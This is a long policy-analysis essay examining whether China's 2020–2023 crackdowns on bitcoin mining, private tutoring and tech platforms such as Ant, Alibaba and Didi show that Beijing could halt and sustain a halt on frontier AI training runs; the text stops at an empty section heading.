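# China's 2020–2023 crackdowns on crypto mining, private tutoring and tech platforms as evidence about halting frontier AI

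## Three crackdowns and the argument drawn from them

Between November 2020 and July 2023 the Chinese government closed the country's bitcoin mines, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and fined or restructured its largest internet companies. The campaigns overlapped, and commentators often treat them as a single crackdown. They are now also cited in debates about AI, on the reasoning that if Beijing could shut an industry within weeks, it could also stop Chinese companies from building ever more powerful AI systems, and keep them stopped. Whether that follows depends partly on what "stop" means, because a halt is an order that makes an activity cease, while a fine, a delay or a forced restructuring lets it continue.

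### The industries and the authorities

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. In Bitcoin mining, specialised computers secure the network by competing to solve puzzles, and the winner of each round earns new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, so Chinese miners set up where power was cheap, near the dams of Sichuan or the coal plants of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that in spring 2020 China had about two thirds of the world's hash rate, the total computing power devoted to mining. According to Al Majalla's *Beijing pushes for AI regulation*, money laundering drove much of the mining boom, with traders paying for power in yuan and selling the coins for dollars.

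Private tutoring grew out of China's competitive school exams. Parents bought evening and weekend lessons because other parents did. By 2020 much of the business had moved online, and online tutoring firms raised more than $10 billion in venture funding that year (Fortune, *Beijing’s concerns about overworked students upend the plans of China’s edtech startups*, 2021). Alibaba and Tencent were among the investors, so the tutoring ban also hit companies that were already in trouble with regulators for other reasons.

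Platform companies are large internet firms that connect buyers, sellers or users and set the terms between them. Alibaba runs online marketplaces, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Didi matches passengers with drivers. The China Project's *The tech crackdown is officially over* puts the biggest Chinese tech companies' loss in value during the campaign at more than a trillion dollars.

Several layers of authority took part. At the top, the Party centre, meaning the leading organs of the Chinese Communist Party under general secretary Xi Jinping, sets the political line. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, turns that line into government policy, and ministries and national regulators write and enforce the rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles monopolies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles data and online content, and the National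 Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. These agencies compete for influence. Officials judge an agency's standing partly by the order in which agencies sign a regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

Provincial and city governments carry out much of the enforcement. When the central government wants quick results from them, it often turns to campaign-style enforcement, a short, intense drive in which many agencies pursue one goal at once. But local governments have their own stake in AI. Since 2017 they have competed to become AI hubs, with subsidies and research parks, and an order to halt AI would require them to shut down what they had paid to attract.

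### From November 2020 to July 2023

In early November 2020 regulators suspended the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate. A government meeting that December denounced the "disorderly expansion of capital", and in April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion. Provinces closed bitcoin mines in May and June. In July the CAC began investigating Didi just after the company listed in New York, and on 24 July the Party and the State Council issued the double reduction policy, which cut homework and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects for students in compulsory schooling. Regulators fined Didi more than 8 billion yuan ($1.28 billion) in July 2022. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, Party secretary of the central bank, told Xinhua that the "special rectification" of 14 large tech companies was basically complete and that "normalized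 supervision" would follow. Regulators fined Ant in July 2023. That month, after scholars and companies had objected to the April draft of the rules for generative AI, the CAC, the NDRC and five other agencies published a softer final version.

Officials gave different reasons for each industry. They said mining created financial risk and wasted energy. They said tutoring cost families too much and exhausted children, a worry Xi had voiced in March 2021. Against the platforms they cited monopoly, data security and the "disorderly expansion of capital", a slogan they also used against online education. According to Fortune (2021), the government's 14th Five-Year Plan, released in spring 2021, had marked a list of sectors for regulation or containment, including the platform economy, after-school tutoring, illegal financial activities and energy-intensive projects. The list does not name Bitcoin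 mining, but mining fits under the last two headings.

Outside observers add motives that officials stressed less. The Carnegie Endowment points to Xi's campaign against wealth inequality, the Party's concern for political control around its centenary in 2021, and a strong economy that seemed able to absorb the disruption. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues more bluntly in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that officials in Beijing thought video games had no real place in the high-growth, high-technology future they wanted, and that private tutoring was a wasteful race to the bottom in exam preparation. If he is right, AI is in the opposite position. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030, and the leadership has since treated AI as a strategic technology that it considers necessary to national power and protects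 in its plans.

### What halting frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Each model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process text, images and code, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The finished model can then serve millions of users on other machines.

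An order to halt frontier AI need not affect the chatbots that people already use. It would forbid new large training runs and perhaps some of the research that makes them more productive. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty along these lines to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban large-scale training, limit research and have an international body monitor developers. Scher concedes that compliance would be hard to verify, especially because harmless and dangerous AI work can look alike.

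Chinese developers are behind the American leaders, by three to nine months according to Chan in May 2026. A Chinese halt would stop the training of the best Chinese models, whether or not they were the best in the world, but would not by itself stop the training of American ones.

### The argument

The case for thinking that China could halt frontier AI has five premises.

1. Beijing stopped bitcoin mining, for-profit tutoring and the offending conduct of the platform companies quickly, by order.
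2. The powers that it used also reach AI developers.
3. It could see frontier AI work well enough to know whether the work had stopped.
4. The leadership would want a halt.
5. It would hold to the halt once the costs appeared.

Therefore China could halt frontier AI quickly and keep it halted.

The first three premises concern whether the state can stop the activity, the fourth whether it wants to, and the fifth whether it keeps the order in force. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "could" in the conclusion. If "could" means only that Beijing has the power, the argument doesn't need the fourth premise and needs only a weak form of the fifth, that the state would be able to keep the order in force if it chose. If it means that other governments may plan on a Chinese halt, the argument needs all five. The crackdowns are direct evidence for the first premise, and the easing of 2022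 and 2023 is evidence about the fifth. For the other three, the crackdowns are at best an analogy, so those premises need evidence about AI itself.

Nobody seems to have published the whole chain in this form. Writers defend or attack single links, often with some other conclusion in mind.

The first link is well supported, at least for mining and tutoring. The Wire China describes online tutoring and mobile gaming as industries "banned out of existence or frozen in place by regulatory fiat". In online arguments about AI policy, people cite the tutoring ban against the view that no government can restrain a race. They point out that tutoring was also a race, since each family paid because the others did, and that the industry still shrank drastically. Al Majalla calls the crypto case "a more hopeful tale for regulators", because Chinese tech and finance firms mostly stayed out of crypto after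 the crackdown while Western firms lost money on it. But the lesson it draws is that Beijing might steer AI investment away from scams and so reach its 2030 goal. That is a precedent for disciplining an industry the state wants to grow, so it supports a halt only indirectly.

Chan is fairly definite about the second premise, the reach of the state's powers. The party-state sets the rules, AI companies must register their models in advance and follow censorship requirements, and officials can put pressure on companies in many ways; he hears "echoes" of the earlier campaign against internet firms. He adds that the AI labs do not simply follow Beijing's direction, because the failure of central planning under Mao taught Beijing to leave them room to compete. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) compares AI with the internet, which the Party once feared as a threat to its existence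 and then brought under control through censorship and a tight hold on the largest companies. AI firms appear to take the threat of state action seriously. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, warned in a filing that it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance.

Chan's doubt that China is running a secret AGI programme, though it addresses a different question, gives the third premise some support. He doubts it partly because the United States would notice the scale of the chips, energy and construction required. If foreign intelligence services could spot a project of that size, the Chinese authorities presumably could too. This inference does not cover smaller training runs or research on a few hundred chips, where Scher's worry about telling one kind of work from another fully applies.

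Most of the published dispute is about the fourth premise. Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that self-interest will lead Beijing to intervene. "They like their power", he said of the Chinese government in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, and asked why it would let a Chinese company build something that took that power away. Katja Grace argues more generally in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that any rational government should fear losing power to automated systems whose goals nobody can verify, and that China would be well placed to propose a mutual slowdown.

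Grace's essay also contains a small game that shows how the best choice can depend on what the other side does. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, a lone builder who survives takes ten units from the other player, and if anyone builds there is some chance of a disaster that costs both players ten. If that chance is one half, each player does best by copying the other. Against a player who abstains, building has an expected payoff of −1 and abstaining has 0. Against a player who builds, building yields −6 and abstaining −10. With the other payoffs fixed, abstaining is the better reply to a player who abstains once the chance of disaster passes 45 per cent, but it is the better reply to a player who builds only above 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, as Grace says, but the gap between the two thresholds matters for the premise, because a leadership that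 was seriously afraid of AI might want a joint halt and still refuse to halt alone.

Salib (2026) argues similarly in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Recent statements by Chinese officials and advisers count against the fourth premise, at least for now. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime, yet Beijing rejected American calls to slow down. So the fear that Tegmark counts on exists, but it has not produced a wish to halt. The foreign ministry called one American proposal for a coordinated slowdown "fearmongering".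 When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao advises the leadership and does not speak for it, but his position matches the foreign ministry's.

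Chan thinks Beijing is not preoccupied with AGI and cares more about robots, cheap models and wide use. He cites its cool response when Washington allowed sales of better Nvidia chips, which a government racing to build AGI would have bought up at once. If he is right, China's leaders would lose less than American leaders would by giving up the largest training runs, but they would also have less reason to think a halt necessary.

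The most relevant work on the fifth premise is the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, which finds a cycle. The leadership loosens control and pushes growth when it feels technologically behind, and tightens again when it feels strong. The crackdown came in a confident phase, and the shock of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a weak economy helped to end it. If this pattern holds, a halt would be most at risk when China seemed to be falling behind, as it would if China halted alone. *The Great American Tech “Crackdown” Is Looking Like China’s*, an essay in the Interconnect newsletter, stresses an effect that outlasted the crackdown: Chinese founders and investors became unwilling to make a large bet without being sure that the government approved, and some moved abroad.

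Whether a halt lasts matters more for AI than it did for tutoring, because an AI halt that fails late may be worse than none. *Pause For Thought*, a review of an earlier debate about pausing AI, includes the objection that chips would keep improving during a pause. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated hardware, and progress that might have come in steps, with time to find and fix faults, would come in one jump.

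## What counts as halting an industry: Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The first premise, that Beijing stopped what it set out to stop, needs closer examination for the platform companies. The word "crackdown" covers four measures that regulators used against them, only some of which required anything to stop.

A ban forbids a practice or a product. A suspension holds up one transaction or service until the authorities let it go ahead. A restructuring order makes a company change its ownership, divisions or business practices while it keeps trading. A fine penalizes a company for past conduct and stops nothing by itself, although regulators usually attach it to a ban. Only a ban is a halt in the full sense, though a suspension with no end date can come close for the transaction or service it covers.

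| Company | Ban | Suspension | Restructuring | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Xianghubao, a mutual aid platform | Stock-market listing, from November 2020 | Financial units moved into a holding company; payments separated from lending | 7.123 billion yuan, July 2023 |
| Alibaba | Exclusivity terms for merchants, April 2021 | – | Sixteen demands for correction, with three years of compliance reports | 18.228 billion yuan, April 2021 |
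| Didi | Unlawful collection of personal data | New sign-ups and app downloads, July 2021 to January 2023 | Overhaul of data handling | 8.026 billion yuan, July 2022 |

### Ant Group

Ant runs Alipay, a payments app with hundreds of millions of users, and by 2020 it was also selling them loans, investments and insurance. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. On 24 October, the day after Ant set its share price, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, spoke at a finance summit in Shanghai. In the unofficial translation on the blog Interconnected, Ma likens the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a seniors' club. He complains of a "pawnshop mentality" in banks that rely on collateral, and says China is good at intervening in business but poor at watching how it develops.

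On Monday 2 November four financial regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma along with Ant's chairman, Eric Jing, and its chief executive, Simon Hu, China Daily reported. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". Ant then froze the Hong Kong half of the sale. According to Reuters' *Ant Group's US$37b listing suspended in Shanghai and HK* (2020), the company had raised about $37 billion for what would have been the largest stock-market debut in history, and trading was two days away. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters postponed the Shanghai offering and moved to refund investors. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant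 Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as the company's and the underwriters' own decision.

The exchange stopped the listing within a day of the summons by withholding its consent, which it could do because a company cannot list without an exchange. Nobody had to inspect Ant or rely on its assurances. But this stopped a sale of shares, while Alipay kept handling payments and Ant kept lending.

Changing Ant's business took far longer. *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) reports that the central bank ordered Ant to fold its financial units into a holding company, open its payments app to competitors and stop improperly tying payments to other products such as loans. The Financial Times reported in 2021, according to Hong Kong Free Press, that regulators had also told Alipay to spin off its micro-loan business and pass the customer data behind its lending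 decisions to a new credit-scoring venture, partly owned by the state. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant and kept about 6.2 per cent of the votes. This further delayed a listing, because after a change of control a company must wait three years to list on China's main domestic market, two years for Shanghai's technology board and one year for Hong Kong.

The fine came on 7 July 2023, more than two and a half years after the suspension. At 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), it was less than the 9.6 billion yuan Ant had earned in a single quarter, as Chen and Liu point out. The central bank also ordered Ant to shut Xianghubao, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Ends Crackdown on Fintech, Shifts to Supervising Industry*, so Ant lost one product and kept the rest. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at 567.1 billion yuan, about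 75 per cent below its value at the planned listing. Ant chose that price, and a valuation reflects expected profit, so the figure cannot show how much of the activity stopped. It does suggest that the restructuring had changed the kind of company Ant was. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Chen and Liu quote, called the result "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier".

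The reason for the suspension is also unclear. The official reason was that Ant did not comply with new capital requirements, but many observers thought Ma's speech had provoked the suspension. If they are right, the episode is strong evidence of what Beijing can do to a businessman who embarrasses it, but weaker evidence of a settled policy on online lending.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's case comes closest to a true halt. It concerned exclusivity, which Chinese merchants called "choose one of two". *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）* (2022), the annual enforcement report of China's anti-monopoly bureau (国家反垄断局), describes how from 2015 Alibaba forbade merchants on its marketplaces to open shops on rival platforms or join their sales promotions. Alibaba enforced the ban through its platform rules, data and algorithms, with rewards for compliance and penalties for violations.

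The market regulator opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020, and Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* describes a dawn raid on the company that day. The regulator presented its charges on 6 April 2021 and published its decision on 10 April. It could move that fast because Alibaba had given up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The decision ordered Alibaba to stop the practice and fined it 18.228 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales of 455.7 billion yuan. A separate guidance letter set out sixteen demands for correction, and Alibaba had to report on its compliance for three years.

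In its report for 2021, the anti-monopoly bureau stated that the practice of requiring merchants to sell on only one platform had "basically stopped" across the platform economy. On 30 August 2024, after Alibaba's three years of reporting ended, the market regulator announced that the company had "completely stopped" it, according to China Fund News' *The SAMR Announced Alibaba’s Three-Year Antitrust Review Comes to a Close* (2024). Both statements come from the authority that gave the order, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. Market share estimates are consistent with the official account. Jing Daily's *Alibaba concludes regulatory overhaul* (2024) cites DBS Bank's estimate that Alibaba held 52 per cent of Chinese e-commerce in 2021 and Goldman Sachs's estimate of 41 per cent in 2023, with JD.com at 20 and Pinduoduo at 19. But the two banks may have defined the market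 differently, and a rival can also gain share by selling more cheaply.

Alibaba was slower to comply with a request that required a different concession. Since 2021 the authorities had asked the big platforms to stop blocking one another's services, yet Tencent's WeChat Pay stayed unavailable on Alibaba's two main shopping sites. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* reports that progress was slow until late 2023, when a weak economy was already pushing the companies to trim side businesses. Alibaba complied with the two demands at very different speeds under the same regulator, though the comparison isn't quite fair because a request to open up carries less legal force than an order to stop.

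The ban on exclusivity was easier to police than most because Alibaba had to tell each merchant what it must not do, and merchants and rival platforms had every reason to complain if the demands came back. The regulator also applied the ban to other platforms. In April 2021 it called in 34 leading platforms and checked what they had corrected. That October it fined Meituan, a food-delivery company, 3.442 billion yuan for the same practice and made it return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits that restaurants had paid under exclusive contracts. It went further with one transaction in July 2021, when it forbade the merger of Huya and Douyu, two game-streaming companies that then went on operating separately.

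### Didi

Didi sold $4.4 billion of shares in New York at the end of June 2021, although regulators had asked it to wait while they reviewed its handling of data, according to Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*. Two days later the authorities opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July the CAC told app stores to remove its main app, and on 9 July it extended the order to 25 others.

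These orders let Didi keep operating, and anyone who already had the app could still hail a ride. Reuters' *Didi revenue falls as China's regulatory crackdown hits business* (2021) reports that revenue fell only 1.7 per cent in the quarter of the removal. Revenue fell 13 per cent in the next quarter and 19 per cent over the whole of 2022, though Didi blamed the 2022 fall on Covid outbreaks that kept people at home, as South China Morning Post's *Ride-hailing giant Didi Global narrows losses despite China’s cybersecurity fine* (2023) reports. Market share is a better measure of the orders' effect, because Covid hit Didi's competitors too. It fell from 90 per cent before the clampdown to 70 per cent between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023).

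On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, a little over 4 per cent of its annual revenue, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, one million yuan each. In a question-and-answer statement explaining the decision, translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, an unnamed CAC official listed sixteen violations involving about 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including facial recognition data, precise locations and screenshots from users' photo albums. The violations had begun in June 2015 and, by the official's account, "continued to this day".

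That last detail deserves more attention than the size of the fine. By then Didi had been under review for a year. Its apps were out of the stores, it could not sign up new customers, and investigators were collecting technical evidence from it. The official still accused it of refusing clear instructions, "feigning compliance", evading supervision and failing to fully correct problems it had been ordered to fix. This is the accuser's account, and the CAC kept part of its evidence secret on national security grounds. Brussee, in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector*, suspects that national security was the real motive for the case. But the CAC had no obvious reason to invent a failure of its own supervision.

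Didi resumed signing up users on 16 January 2023, eighteen months after the suspension. Its main app was back in Apple's and the Android app stores within days, but its car-pooling app was still missing, according to the South China Morning Post. In March 2023 Didi averaged 28.2 million transactions a day, 42 per cent more than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 its platforms at home and abroad handled a record 5.05 billion transactions, according to Quartr's *DiDi Global Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Didi said that it had comprehensively corrected its data practices, and the authorities accepted this, but outsiders have no way to check it.

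### A pause inside working companies

Beijing stopped a share sale, a contract term, an insurance-like product and, as far as outsiders can tell, some kinds of data collection. It closed none of the three companies, which kept their customers and most of their staff.

A ban on new large training runs would probably take the same form. Alibaba runs shopping platforms as well as developing AI models, and it could keep selling cloud computing and offering its existing chatbots. The comparison is weaker for a company such as Zhipu, whose main product is its models. Those models would lose their value without successors, so a long pause might slowly close the company. Beijing could also close AI laboratories outright, but it has little reason to if it wants AI in as many factories and offices as possible.

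If this is right, the platform cases are more useful than their modest results suggest, because they show how a government polices a forbidden practice inside a company it wants to keep. They also show why some of its quickest successes may not carry over to AI. Ant needed the exchange's consent to list, Didi's new customers had to go through app stores that the CAC could instruct, and Alibaba's exclusivity depended on merchants. In each case, someone outside the company could block or report the activity. When an AI developer rents the machines for a training run, their owner could do the same. But the largest developers run their own machines, and their employees would be best placed to notice a forbidden run. The nearest precedent is therefore Didi's handling of data, where a company under close investigation apparently kept doing part of what the regulator had told it to stop.

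An order enforced by investigation after the event would often come too late to stop a training run, even though the CAC did catch Didi and a large run is much more conspicuous than a badly designed phone app. The market regulator took three and a half months to issue its order after opening its case against Alibaba, and the CAC took a year over Didi, while a training run can be over in weeks. Didi could in principle delete data that it should not have collected, but a company that has finished a forbidden model can copy and hide the file, and its engineers will remember what they learned. Beijing would do better to make developers obtain a permit before each large run, so that AI training faced a check in advance, as Ant did at the exchange. Blocking the release of new models would be simpler and closer to what Chinese regulators already do, but it would not stop companies from training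 them.

Fines on the scale of the platform cases would add little deterrence. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth *G* to a company, which expects to pay a fine *F* with probability *p*. If it cares only about money, it will hold back when *pF* is greater than *G*. Alibaba and Didi each paid around 4 per cent of a year's sales. If a developer thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being fined, a fine of that size deters only runs worth less than 2 per cent of its annual sales. A company that expects the next model to decide its future will value the run far more than that. A fine set as a share of sales would be even less of a deterrent to a young AI company that has little revenue but expects to grow quickly.

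The authorities have harsher measures than fines, and the CAC official's list of penalties includes suspending a business, closing websites, removing apps and punishing the people responsible. A company that is still operating has much more to lose from these penalties than one the state has already closed, so it has more reason to cooperate. Didi lost a large part of its market while it waited for permission to take on new users, and Alibaba, with the rest of its business exposed, did not ask for a hearing. A developer that knew the state would freeze sign-ups for its chatbot, or its whole cloud business, until inspectors were satisfied might well stop a training run without waiting for a fine. The Didi order also shows that the state can make this threat without cutting off the public, since it kept out new users but let existing ones continue.

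The same arrangement makes a pause easy to undo. A developer that goes on serving its old models keeps its chips, engineers and data, and could start a new training run soon after the order lapsed. Didi's app was back in the stores within days of approval. Ant's position was harder to restore because the state had altered the company itself. An equivalent for AI might put the largest groups of chips into a separate, partly state-owned company, as regulators reportedly wanted for Ant's customer data. Inspectors would then have one place to watch, but the government would also hold the machines and could use them to train its own models if it changed its mind.

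The regulator declared itself satisfied with Alibaba and Didi, and that may be enough for domestic purposes. But a foreign government deciding whether to hold back its own AI companies in return would need a way to check compliance, and neither case offers one.

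## How an order becomes a shutdown: bitcoin mining in May and June 2021

Bitcoin mining had no head office whose managers a regulator could summon, as Alibaba, Ant and Didi did. In early 2021 the machines stood in sheds and data centres across several western provinces, often beside remote power stations, and local officials had invited many of the miners in. To close the mines, Beijing needed provinces, prefectures, power companies and banks to act at once, including some that earned money from the miners. It used campaign-style enforcement to make them act.

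### How a campaign works

Chinese officials normally work by routine, which leaves those at the bottom a good deal of discretion. Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, attributes this to the country's size and its long chain of command. Local officials know more than their superiors about local conditions, and they decide what to report. But few formal rules protect them, and their careers depend largely on the judgement of the official above, who can intervene in their work at will.

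A campaign exploits that dependence. The top leaders signal that one goal now takes priority, each level passes the demand down with short deadlines and heavier penalties, and departments that normally work separately cooperate. An official who waits for better information looks as if he is shielding someone. This makes campaigns fast but also prone to overshooting. Zhou's main example dates from 1768, when rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials judged, correctly, that the incidents were isolated. The emperor took them for a disguised rebellion and punished officials for covering it up, so the rest ignored their own judgement and hunted for conspirators. Eight months after the first reports, he had to call off the campaign because there was no conspiracy.

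Campaigns fade because they depend on the leadership's attention. In *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) attribute their effect on pollution control to extra resources and a shift in power, and neither lasts by itself once that attention ends. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* describes the resulting pattern in Chinese law enforcement, in which weak periods follow strong ones. In strong periods, inspections are frequent, sanctions are tough, the central authorities watch local enforcers, and companies have less influence.

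*Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) tested whether the effect can last, using data on industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the central government began sending inspection teams in 2016, the firms that contributed most to a city's industrial output broke emission standards most often. The environment ministry already had nearly complete emissions data from automatic monitors, but the local bureau had reasons to go easy on the city's most valuable firms. The pattern disappeared once the inspections started, and it did not return between visits because firms and officials expected the teams to come back. The later journal version reports more cautiously that the gaps in compliance narrowed. A leading AI developer would be similarly valuable to its home city, so a single wave of inspections would probably not keep it compliant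 for long.

### What Beijing had tolerated

Beijing had acted against cryptocurrency before without restricting mining. In 2013 it barred financial institutions from using or trading cryptocurrency, and in 2017 it shut domestic trading platforms and banned the launch of new coins, according to Sixth Tone's *After Inner Mongolia Bitcoin Ban, Sichuan Mulls Mining Shutdown* (2021). George, Han and Salvo (2026) note in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* that the 2017 rules did not cover mining, and they cite an estimate that 77 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China in 2018.

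Officials saw trading as a risk to household savings and a way for money to leave the country, but they saw mining as a use for spare electricity and a source of growth in poor regions. In 2019 the NDRC, the national planning agency, included mining in a draft list of industries to be phased out, then removed it from the final version, according to South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. The same year Sichuan designated six remote areas as "model zones" for using surplus hydropower. One of them, Liangshan, attracted five "big data" projects that turned out to be bitcoin mines.

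Inner Mongolia tried to push miners out in September 2019, but CoinDesk's *Inner Mongolia outlines how it may ban crypto mining* describes a narrower drive that targeted data centres and gave firms time to wind down. The region still had dozens of mining companies to close in 2021.

Beijing had power companies, planners and discipline inspectors throughout these years, so the long survival of mining is mostly evidence of what the leadership wanted. When that changed in 2021, the state was able to shut mining down quickly.

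### From Beijing to the provinces

The central government signalled the crackdown on 21 May 2021, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired the 51st meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The State Council's official summary, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about liquidity, small banks and the exchange rate. Mining appears once, among the financial risks, in a call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The summary contains no deadline or penalty and puts no ministry in charge, so provincial officials had to decide when mining would stop, what the penalties would be and who would enforce them.

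Inner Mongolia responded first because it was already in trouble with the central government, which had criticised it in September 2020 for being the only one of 30 provincial-level regions to miss its 2019 energy targets. George and colleagues describe the region's February 2021 draft rules as a ban on new mines only. But Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) reports a plan that month to close every mine by the end of April, and the state news agency Xinhua counted 35 mining companies shut between January and April. The region's campaign was therefore well under way before Liu's meeting.

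On 25 May Inner Mongolia's planners published eight further draft measures, open to public comment until 1 June. They proposed to revoke the licences of telecoms and internet companies that mined, bar data centres involved in mining from the local electricity market, and report to corruption investigators any officials who helped miners. They also proposed a blacklist that would restrict miners' freedom to travel, buy property and register a business, according to Forkast's *Inner Mongolia takes steppes to tighten crypto mining ban*.

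The Xinjiang order of 9 June was harsher but narrower than accounts of a provincial ban suggest. The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) reports that planners in Changji prefecture told officials in one coal-rich industrial park to stop all mining by two o'clock that afternoon. The park held some of the largest mines in the country. The planners cited the State Council meeting as their reason and an existing rule on energy reviews of investment projects as their legal basis, so they needed no new law. Qinghai closed all its mines the same day, but had only about a quarter of one per cent of the world's hash rate.

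Several outlets reported a ban in Yunnan based on a screenshot that proved to be fake. Barrett (2021) explains in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of* that the real instruction, made public on 12 June, concerned mines that avoided the state grid's fees by buying electricity directly from power stations. The province's energy bureau threatened to cut off illegal users by the end of the month. Barrett thought this might amount to a ban in practice, because miners depended on cheap power and would be easy to switch off once on the grid.

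George and colleagues treat these three measures and Sichuan's as strict orders by four provinces to ban mining. But the three were a draft, an order to one industrial park and a campaign against irregular power sales. Miners could still see where policy was heading, and some had begun shipping machines abroad in May.

Energy targets help to explain which provinces moved quickly. On 3 June the NDRC gave nine provinces its most serious warning for missing their targets, according to George and colleagues. The list included Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan, but not Sichuan. Xinjiang and Qinghai acted six days after the warning, and Yunnan acted after nine. For officials under warning, closing mines that used a great deal of power and employed few people was an easy way to improve their figures.

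### Why Sichuan took a month

Sichuan's rivers swell in summer, and its dams then generate more electricity than the province can use or send elsewhere. The wasted power grew from 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2012 to 14.2 billion in 2016, according to The Block's *Sichuan hosts seminar to gauge potential bitcoin mining ban's impact*. Miners bought some of the surplus, trucking machines down from Xinjiang every year for the wet season. Reports in 2021 usually put Sichuan's share of mining at about 10 per cent, but that figure dates from April 2020, before the rains. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 wet season. Beijing's signal therefore came just as miners were arriving to buy Sichuan's spare power.

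The local office of the energy regulator responded by calling a meeting for 2 June to have power companies estimate how much more hydropower would go to waste without the miners. The meeting produced no public decision. TechNode's *Sichuan crypto mining safe from regulation in the short term* (2021), citing two people who knew participants, reported that regulators told miners to add no machines and to plan to leave after September, when the rains end. One of the two said the authorities wanted to spare the local economy a sudden shock.

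That plan lasted about two weeks. On Thursday 17 June the city of Ya'an promised the province to root out mining within a year, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). On Friday the provincial planners and the energy bureau gave local governments until Sunday to close 26 suspected mines that the grid company had identified. Power companies had to check their other customers, cut off any miners at once and report by 25 June. Local governments had to search for more mines and could approve no new ones. According to a translation in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*, the agencies demanded enforcement "without any discount" and reminded local governments of their "political stance". A former miner told AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that working groups came to check that operators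 had switched off and removed their machines.

One possible reason Sichuan gave in is that its hydropower surplus was disappearing, as Barrett (2021) argues in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off*. Drought had cut hydropower in neighbouring Yunnan, aluminium smelters had moved to the region for its clean electricity, and the coastal cities wanted more of it. Sichuan itself had briefly cut miners off in May because the rains were late. All this would have made officials less reluctant to lose the miners, but it doesn't explain why a September deadline was replaced by one two days away. Two very large dams in the region also started generating that June, and the agencies based their order on the 51st meeting and the provincial government's own decision, without citing a power shortage. Pressure from Beijing is the more likely explanation, though nobody seems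 to have reported what passed between Beijing and the province in those two weeks.

Sichuan, the province with the best reason to keep its mines, could protect them for four weeks. A city that had built its economic plans around AI would have more to lose, and might hold out longer or bargain for exemptions.

### The levers

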